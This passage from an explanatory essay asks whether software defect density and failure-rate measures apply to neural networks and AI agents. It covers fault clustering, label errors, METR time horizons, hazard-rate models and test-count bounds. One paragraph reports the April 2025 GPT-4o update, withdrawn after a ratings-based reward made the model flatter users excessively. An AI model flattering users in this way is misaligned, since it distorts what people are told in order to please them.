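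The network with the fewest misclassified images has the most clusters. If the clusters are faults, the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether the clusters could count as faults. For each of the ten largest clusters in each of two networks, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. Before retraining, the network had misclassified all of the clustered images, by definition. Afterwards, the 12-layer network classified 67% of the held-out images correctly on average, and ResNet20 classified 69% correctly. On the other clusters, whose images were not used in the retraining, the averages were 28% and 30%.

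The large gap shows that the clusters are not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that each one has a single cause. The images in a cluster resemble each other and tend to share both a true class and a wrong answer, so a network retrained on most of them should do better on the rest, whatever caused the original failures. Retraining on one cluster also fixed 28% of the failures in the others. If fixing one bug in a program removed more than a quarter of the failures from every other bug, most programmers would conclude that the bugs had never been separate. Some of the improvement in the other clusters may come from retraining itself, because the original data already included many of those images, and the network was trained on them again. The experiment also covered only the largest clusters, 20 out of 364 for the two networks.

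The clustering program had several adjustable settings, including the smallest group that counts as a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried various combinations, inspected the groups by eye, and kept the combination that produced the most compact and best-separated groups. This is reasonable, but it favors tidy clusters. The description of each image's appearance also came from a different network, so replacing that network could change the number of faults even if the network under test stayed the same. Finally, they dropped the images that belonged to no cluster, reasoning that the number of clusters would then be a minimum number of faults. But an isolated failure may be the only sign of a very rare fault, like the ones Adams found at IBM.

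*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) applied the same method to larger networks. The method gave 319 faults for a network that sorts images into 10 classes, 690 for one with 100 classes and 5,801 for one with 1,000. The network with 5,801 faults has 101 layers, fewer than the 152 in the network with 690. Its dataset was also by far the largest, with about 1.3 million images compared with 60,000 for each of the others. The fault counts may reflect the difficulty of the task and the amount of data at least as much as the networks themselves.

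The method can still be useful for its intended purpose. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues wanted to help testers who can check only a few images and want to avoid repeatedly finding the same problem. With 100 test images, their tool's selections covered 75 different clusters, and the next-best method's covered 68. This kind of comparison can still be valid if the clusters are somewhat arbitrary, because both methods are measured against the same ones. Predicting how often the network will fail, however, requires an actual number of faults.

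### One hundred failures, five faults or forty

Suppose a network that reads traffic signs gets 100 photographs wrong in a test of 2,000. An engineer sorts the 100 by what is unusual about the picture and finds five groups of 20: darkness, snow, glare, stickers on the sign, and branches in front of it. A colleague notices that each group contains the same eight kinds of sign. Sorting by both condition and kind of sign gives 5 × 8 = 40 groups, with two or three photographs in each.

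The two engineers are describing the same network and the same 100 failures, and the photographs are consistent with both of their totals. But the totals give different results in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, *et*/*N*. After 10,000 hours of use, if the bound's other assumptions hold, the first engineer can promise at least 5,437 hours between failures and the second only 680.

Retraining probably wouldn't settle whether darkness counts as one fault or eight. The engineers could add photographs of stop signs at night to the training data, retrain the network, and test it on all the signs at night. Equal improvement on every sign would indicate one fault, while improvement on stop signs alone would indicate eight. Judging by the experiment of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, stop signs would probably improve a great deal and the others somewhat, which supports neither count. The result could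 also change with the number of photographs added or the length of the retraining.

Counts of faults in code are imprecise too. Once the programmer has found the missing rule in the leap-year function, people could reasonably count one fault or two, but not eight.

### The missing specification

A fault in code, such as the missing century rule, is a departure from what somebody intended. A network can fail even when it does everything its developers asked for. The leap-year network's developers asked for a low loss on the training examples, and the loss was low on all 199.

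*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that some of a network's apparent faults can come from useful patterns it learned in training. The researchers altered photographs so that a network classified, for example, a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person, the resulting dataset was full of wrong labels. Yet a new network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that do go with cats in ordinary photographs. A network that relies on these patterns is doing what its training rewarded. It fails only by a standard that the training didn't include, which is that it should rely on the same features people do.

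Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing adversarial examples that fooled a network but were no use for training a new one to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues answered that their thesis required only some adversarial examples to come from useful patterns, and accepted that others could be bugs. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether networks have faults, but it shows that a wrong answer can come from a pattern the network was right to learn, given its data, and that nobody can tell from the wrong answer alone whether it did.

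Data can also leave the desired behaviour open. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and other tasks. As Ben Braiek and Khomh summarise the findings, many models that score equally well on test data similar to their training data behave very differently in real use. Models could diverge even when they differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Two such models come from the same correct program and the same data, and both meet the only written requirement, which is the test score. If one fails in a hospital and the other does not, it is unclear whether the first has a fault.

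Ben Braiek and Khomh also conclude that if good and bad models can have the same score, a developer cannot tell from the score whether the training program has a bug.

### How safety standards draw the line

Carmakers have had to settle some of this vocabulary to certify vehicles, and they work with two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which include random hardware failures and systematic faults such as design mistakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as built but is not good enough. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 21448 also covers misuse that the makers could have foreseen.

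*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this distinction to sort problems with cameras, radar and similar sensors. A crash in a sensor's built-in software falls under ISO 26262. Fog that scatters a sensor's signal falls under ISO 21448, which does not apply to faults that ISO 26262 covers. Some cases are on the border between the two, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis.

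For AI in cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) keeps the division by extending ISO 26262 to an AI system's malfunctions and ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies. Its scope lists three sources of risk: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. On a natural reading, a script that scrambles the training labels is a systematic error, while a correctly trained network that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat has an output insufficiency. Much of what researchers count as faults when they cluster failures would then not be faults in the carmakers' vocabulary. Jahangirova and colleagues, however, call a functional insufficiency a fault whenever human error causes it.

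Engineers in other fields define faults and failures differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "error", "fault" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts the definitions in the software engineering vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. Its definition of failure includes a system's inability to perform "within specified limits". If the limit specified for Courtney's network is a minimum accuracy of 60%, its two wrong answers out of six are not a system failure, because its accuracy is still 67%.

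Calling a problem an insufficiency rather than a fault has practical consequences. An engineer can fix a fault, but an insufficiency is a matter of degree, so the engineer has to argue that what remains is acceptable. ISO asks each project to make its own argument that its AI is safe. It does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too fast.

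### Written software also lacks complete specifications

Specifications do not cleanly separate code from networks, because code can meet its specification and still fail. The A320 at Warsaw overran the runway with software that met its requirements exactly. ISO 21448 calls incomplete requirements that contribute to a hazard a "specification insufficiency", and uses "performance insufficiency" for cases where the technology is not capable enough. Both terms can apply to systems that are not learned. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies them to a program that plans a car's path by model predictive control, in which engineers write equations for how the car moves and the program repeatedly calculates the best next manoeuvre.

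Requirements can also be missing above the level of the network. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The paper's own statistical methods apply largely unchanged whether or not a component was learned, although learned components need extra care because they may have overfitted their data.

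So the difference between code and networks is partly one of degree, as defenders of the comparison rightly say. A program that interacts with roads, weather and people will meet situations its programmers never considered, and the resulting failures are no easier to count in advance than a network's. If anything, they show that defect density always left out some software failures.

Nearly every line of a written program was meant to do something specific, whereas no author had an intention for any particular weight in a trained network. After Warsaw, an engineer could state the missing requirement in a sentence and change the condition that released the brakes. Even where a program's requirements are incomplete, a reviewer can count the lines that don't do what their authors intended, though the count won't be complete. Reviewers of a trained network can do the same for the training program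 and, with more work, for the labels, but not for the weights.

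## Is there a measure of size to divide by?

Even if engineers agreed on how to count learned faults, they would need a measure of size to calculate a density. Lines of code work for written programs because a person writes each line, and each line is roughly one chance to make a mistake. If programmers get one line in a hundred wrong and testers catch nine out of ten mistakes, the finished program has about one fault per thousand lines of code (KLOC), whatever its length. The relation is loose, but in the commercial system that Fenton and Neil discussed, a module's length was a reasonable guide to how many faults it had.

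### Parameters

The number of weights is the obvious candidate for a network, but an engineer can change it without changing anything the network does. Take a small network that passes 10 input numbers to 100 units and adds up the units' results to get one output. It has 1,000 weights going into the units and 100 coming out, or 1,100 in all. Now copy every unit along with its incoming weights, and halve the outgoing weight of each unit and its copy. If a unit used to contribute *w* · *h* to the output, it and its copy together contribute

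(*w*/2) · *h* + (*w*/2) · *h* = *w* · *h*

The network's output for every possible input is unchanged, so it fails on the same inputs as before. But it now has 2,200 weights, twice as many, so its "faults per weight" have halved. Doing this ten times would cut the density by a factor of 1,024.

Pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little, has the opposite effect. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, cut the image network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and retrained the remaining weights, with no loss of accuracy. If the number of faults stayed the same, the number of faults per weight rose about ninefold.

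Programmers can pad code too, by spreading one statement over three lines or copying a function instead of reusing it. But padding takes work and brings its own mistakes. A copied function contains the original's faults, and someone who later corrects one copy may forget the other. So even in a padded program, the number of lines is related to the number of chances to make a mistake. By contrast, an engineer can widen a network's layer by changing one number in a settings file from 512 to 1,024, and training fills in the new weights. The engineer has only one chance to make a mistake, however many weights the change adds.

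### Larger networks usually make fewer errors

More code usually means more faults, whereas larger networks trained on more data usually make fewer errors. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the average loss in predicting the next word fragment, *N* is the number of weights (not the number of faults, as in earlier formulas), and *D* is the number of word fragments in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the network, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Doubling *N* reduces the second term by about a fifth.

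Even with the sign reversed, the number of weights alone is a poor guide. The language model Gopher has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion fragments, for which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which they trained to test the formula, has only 70 billion weights but was trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most of the other tests they ran.

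Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer of the failures that matter to users. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. It gave models a complete plan for a simple task, so they only had to carry it out. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

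But larger language models sometimes do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes eleven tasks where this happens, found through a public contest. In one, the model has to finish a famous quotation with a different word from the usual one, and larger models are more likely to recite the original. On some of the tasks, still larger models did better again. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports another case, in which early models often avoided difficult questions, while larger models with more training in following instructions tended to give plausible wrong answers. Whether the larger models fail more depends partly on whether avoiding a question counts as a failure.

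The exceptions show only that size can make particular failures more common, whereas a density per weight would require errors in general to rise with the number of weights.

### Occasions for human error in training

If lines of code matter because people write them, the closest equivalent in a network is the human work that goes into training it. People label examples, write demonstrations (sample answers for a model to imitate) and set the reward rules that the training program uses to score the model's own answers. An auditor can measure how often people get the labels wrong.

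In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated how many labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and paid people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

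The average of 33 wrong labels per thousand falls within Cobb and Mills's range of 20 to 60 fixes per thousand lines of ordinary code only by coincidence. These audits covered test sets, where a wrong label makes testers misjudge a network but does not cause it to fail. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were more prone to reproduce the datasets' systematic labelling errors, so a larger network could score higher than a smaller one that was more often right.

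Wrong labels in the training data can cause failures, but the number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the number of failures. Rolnick and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled MNIST digit. About 89% of the labels were wrong, yet a network trained on them classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. The errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, so each digit's correct label was still slightly more common than any other.

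Consistent errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 road sign photographs includes 20 of a rare warning sign, all labelled as speed limits. That is only 0.2 wrong labels per thousand, but a network trained on this dataset will probably misread that sign every time.

Reward rules are even harder to include in a count, because a single rule affects every answer it scores. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes had probably combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding that reward was one decision, but it affected conversations on every subject. To add up occasions for error, an engineer would have to decide how many wrong labels such a decision should count as.

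### Learned features

A more speculative unit is the learned feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a famous bridge. If a network is made of features as a program is made of functions, engineers could perhaps divide the number of defects by the number of features.

Nobody can yet count features reliably. The usual method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long list of features. But researchers choose the list's length. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the same model. Longer lists often split one feature into several. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that even two lists of equal length, made from the same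 model and data but with different random starting numbers, shared only about 30% of their features.

### Length of task

It may be better to measure the size of the task. This applies most naturally to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to work through many steps. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and widening its network does not change the length of the task.

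METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter because it is that reliable only on easier tasks.

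Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. An agent has a constant hazard rate *λ*, meaning that for every minute a person would need, it has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then exp(−*λt*), the same formula as for a software fault that has survived *t* hours of use. Setting this equal to 0.5 and then to 0.8 gives the two horizons:

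50% horizon = −ln(0.5)/*λ* = 0.693/*λ*

80% horizon = −ln(0.8)/*λ* = 0.223/*λ*

Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon gives 0.322. The hazard rate cancels, so the ratio should be the same for weak and strong agents. The 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

Ord suggested that a task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. If this is right, *λ* is the closest thing yet to a defect density for agents, because it measures fatal mistakes per unit of work.

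When Ord wrote, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its ratio of 0.25 was close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant half-life predicts. But on the same suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Its ratio was 0.09, whereas a constant half-life of 289 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

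### Why the ratio might be so low

Some of the gap may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 289 minutes ran from 109 to 1,225. If the true figure were 109, the half-life model would predict 35 minutes at 80% reliability, close to the 27 that METR found. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of the suite's tasks took people one to four hours. A commenter in the discussion of Opus 4.5 noted that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. No hazard rate could produce that pattern if length were all that mattered, because the longer tasks would include more chances to fail. According to another comment there, the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly about cybersecurity.

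The way METR fits its curve also matters. If an agent fails a few very easy tasks, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which pulls the 80% horizon down and pushes the 50% horizon up. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) illustrates this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger suite. It also describes a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that had made every curve slightly too flat. The figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction, but those for Opus 4.6 do not:

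| Agent and analysis | 50% horizon (min) | 80% horizon (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (Ord's prediction) | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 | 27 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 719 | about 70 | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in human times | 458 | 76 | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6, if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 540 | over 120 | over 0.22 |

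The old mistake therefore does not fully explain the low ratio, although a few failures on easy tasks can more than halve the ratio. METR is very unsure of the adjustment for errors in human times.

A more interesting possibility is that tasks of the same length differ in hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. It will complete

0.4 × 2^(−27/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−27/1080) = 80%

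of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. The same calculation for 289 minutes gives 50%. These are the horizons of Opus 4.5, yet the agent's hazard rate on any given task never changes. Someone who looked only at the overall success rate would think that the hazard fell about fourteenfold between the start and the 289th minute. In fact, nearly all the attempts that last that long are on the easier kind of task. Unequal faults have the same effect on written programs, where those that cause the most failures tend to go first.

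METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If GPT-5 had even odds on every such task, six attempts at one task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent and length alone determined the odds. Ord had already noted in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could look like a falling hazard rate even if the rate was constant within each task.

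### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*). The scale *s* sets how long the agent typically lasts. The shape *κ* is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls during a task, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton found *κ* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant hazard rate.

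On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.322^(1/*κ*). A *κ* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, while Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 implies a *κ* of about 0.48. Ord therefore expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *κ*, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents.

The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. An engineer who needs an agent to fail less than once in a hundred tasks can't tell from these data which estimate is right.

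Nor can anyone tell from a single success curve whether the hazard falls within tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's type of curve gives a ratio below a quarter, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If a task has a constant hazard rate, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed is

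exp(−*λt*) × exp(−*λt*) = exp(−2*λt*)

which is the chance of completing one task twice as long. The length at which both attempts succeed half the time should therefore be exactly half the ordinary 50% horizon, however much the tasks differ in *λ*. If the hazard falls during tasks, it should be less than half, and if the hazard rises, more than half.

For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, Zhao's estimate is 73% of the ordinary horizon, with a 95% interval of 57% to 87%. None of the agents showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the five strongest on the original suite all showed signs of a rising one. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models become more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes.

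Zhao's result is weaker than those intervals suggest. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be verified from the data. On the larger suite, the evidence of a rising hazard disappears for all ten of the strongest agents when the analysis is limited to tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Even a real effect might mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time. The paper is a preprint by one author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics. Zhao's curve for Opus 4.5, fitted to a subset of METR's tasks, implies an 80%-to-50% ratio of about 0.25, so the 0.09 depends a good deal on how the curve is fitted.

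### Is a minute always the same size?

A denominator should also measure the same thing throughout its range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI models and compared its difficulty with the time people took to do it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

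The task times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's guess.

Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, suggests that a task's length may act as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as a count of chances to fail. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* minutes completes a task of *t* minutes with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than Ord's ratio of 0.32 does. On this view, dividing failures by minutes makes no more sense than dividing lost games by the opponents' ratings.

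METR's rules for choosing tasks make it hard to rule this out. Ord's model treats a 60-minute task as equivalent to six 10-minute tasks in a row. METR leaves out tasks that divide so easily, and would class a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its data are therefore weak evidence on whether agents' failures add up over independent pieces of work, as the model assumes.

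The biggest difficulty is that an agent's hazard rate depends on the kind of work. If the half-life model were right, a horizon of 289 minutes would correspond to about 2.4 fatal mistakes per thousand minutes of software work. But METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, so the same agent would make between 96 and 240 fatal mistakes per thousand minutes of that work. Published defect densities vary even more from one program to another, but a program's defect density does not change when a customer uses it for a different task.

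## Can a failure rate over inputs replace the count of faults?

An agent's hazard rate changes with the kind of work, so it makes a poor measure of size. But software engineers have long used a measure that is meant to change with use. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on the next request it receives:

probability of failure on demand = Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next input is *x*, and these probabilities together make up the operational profile. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and it comes from the oracle, the procedure for deciding whether an output is a failure. If a system's answers vary at random, as a chatbot's usually do, *F*(*x*) is instead the probability that it fails on *x*.

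If 3% of the dates an archive looks up are in 1900, and it looks up no other year that the leap-year function gets wrong, the function's probability of failure on demand in the archive is 3%. In a payroll program that is retired before 2100, it is zero. A neural network that makes the same mistakes has the same probabilities. The formula doesn't use the number of lines of code or faults, so it applies to networks more directly than any other part of software reliability theory. It also weights failures correctly without further data, since a fault like Adams's, which causes a failure once in 5,000 years, adds almost nothing to the sum.

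A failure rate can therefore replace a count of faults for predicting failures, but developers can't tell from it what to repair. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares testing to find faults to driving lessons, and testing to estimate a failure rate to a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds difficult, while an examiner wants to know how she will drive in ordinary traffic. Testers who are looking for faults choose difficult inputs, so the proportion that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. Many benchmarks for language models are closer to the lessons than to the test. Testers can estimate a failure rate from difficult inputs only if they know how much more common those inputs are in the test than in use, and correct for the difference.

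### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose testers draw *n* inputs independently from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

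| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

If one of the three million tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million. The testers then need to run about 4.7 million tests in total, without another failure, to bring the bound back to one in a million.

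Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion daily requests.

Running more tests is easy, but someone has to decide whether each answer is a failure. A service with a billion requests a day handles three million in just over four minutes. At a minute per answer, judging them would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

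### Failure rates too low to test

For aircraft, even running the tests is impractical. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and test budgets rarely allowed more than ten. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

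Butler and Finelli also examine two ways around the problem. One is to repair the program as it fails and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even for a slow system that handles one input a minute. Finding the last of these bugs would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. The same calculation for five other programs gave 19 to 66 years.

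The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 330 billion runs, a failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. To find out, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail on the same input, and those shared failures are as rare as the system failures they were trying to rule out. A company that uses a second neural network to screen the first one's answers has the same difficulty if it wants to multiply their failure rates.

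The main argument doesn't depend on people having written the program, so it applies equally to neural networks. A popular chatbot accumulates trials faster than an airliner, because at a billion requests a day it gets three billion trials in three days. These trials only help with failures that the company can recognise and can tolerate after release. Evidence about catastrophic failures has to be gathered before release.

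The main reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers usually know more about a system than which tests it passed and failed. They may know that similar inputs have the same correct answer, have evidence from before the tests, or be able to look inside the system. Each could reduce the number of tests needed, and researchers have tried all three on neural networks.

### Similar inputs

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the fact that two things which look almost identical normally belong to the same class. Their main example is a network that sorts points in a square into classes, a problem the company Siemens Mobility had set as a challenge. The method has five steps:

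1. Measure how close together points with different correct labels can be. From this distance, Zhao and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. Each should contain points of only one class.
2. Estimate how often inputs in use will fall in each cell, by smoothing the available data points into a continuous density.
3. Decide the correct label for each cell. A cell that contains data takes the label of that data. For an empty cell, run the network on random points and take its most common answer. If a cell contains data with different labels, assume that the network always fails there.
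4. Run the network on random points in each remaining cell, and record the proportion it gets wrong.
5. Multiply each cell's proportion by the probability that an input falls in the cell, and add up the results.

The last step uses the formula for the probability of failure on demand, with cells in place of single inputs. One labelled point provides the correct answer for its whole cell, so testers can run many tests there without labelling each one.

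Zhao and colleagues applied the method to three sets of points and, in a modified form, to two sets of images:

| Data | Error on ordinary test set | Average failure rate of cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
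| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Weighting by use matters in the Siemens example because many inputs fall near the border between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

The difference between the first and last columns is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of the inputs in use. If so, the ordinary test error estimates the same failure rate, yet on the sparse points it is almost ten times as high. Step 3 may be partly responsible, because it counts the network's most common answer in an empty cell as correct, so a network that gets the whole cell wrong gets a perfect score there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the network performs really badly would need another method, such as human labelling. For the images, the estimated failure rate may instead be too high, because the tests use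 small random pixel changes that may never occur in real photographs.

The published confidence bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, only just above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula gives this bound only if the listed variance, 0.000004, is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's brightness into only ten levels would give 10^784 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and examined only the ones that inputs fall in most often. They examined 170,000 cells for the digits and 23,000 for the objects, and gave no confidence bounds for either.

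Neighbouring images have the same correct answer, but adversarial examples show that a network doesn't always give them the same answer. The method can therefore use similarity between inputs to reduce the number of labels needed, but not the number of times the network must be run. This is still useful when labels cost more than computing, which is usually the case.

### Evidence from before the tests

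*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a method that combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs and makes the operational profile explicit. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a language model completes its next *n* tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent and the model has probability *s* of succeeding on each, its reliability is *s*^*n*.

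The assessor first divides the model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The assessor then gives each subdomain a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about its success rate before seeing any results. The priors within a domain are linked, so good results on one kind of coding raise the estimate for another, especially if the other has had few tests. Results in one domain do not affect estimates in another. Finally, the assessor updates the priors with the test results and combines the subdomains' success rates, weighting each by its share of use.

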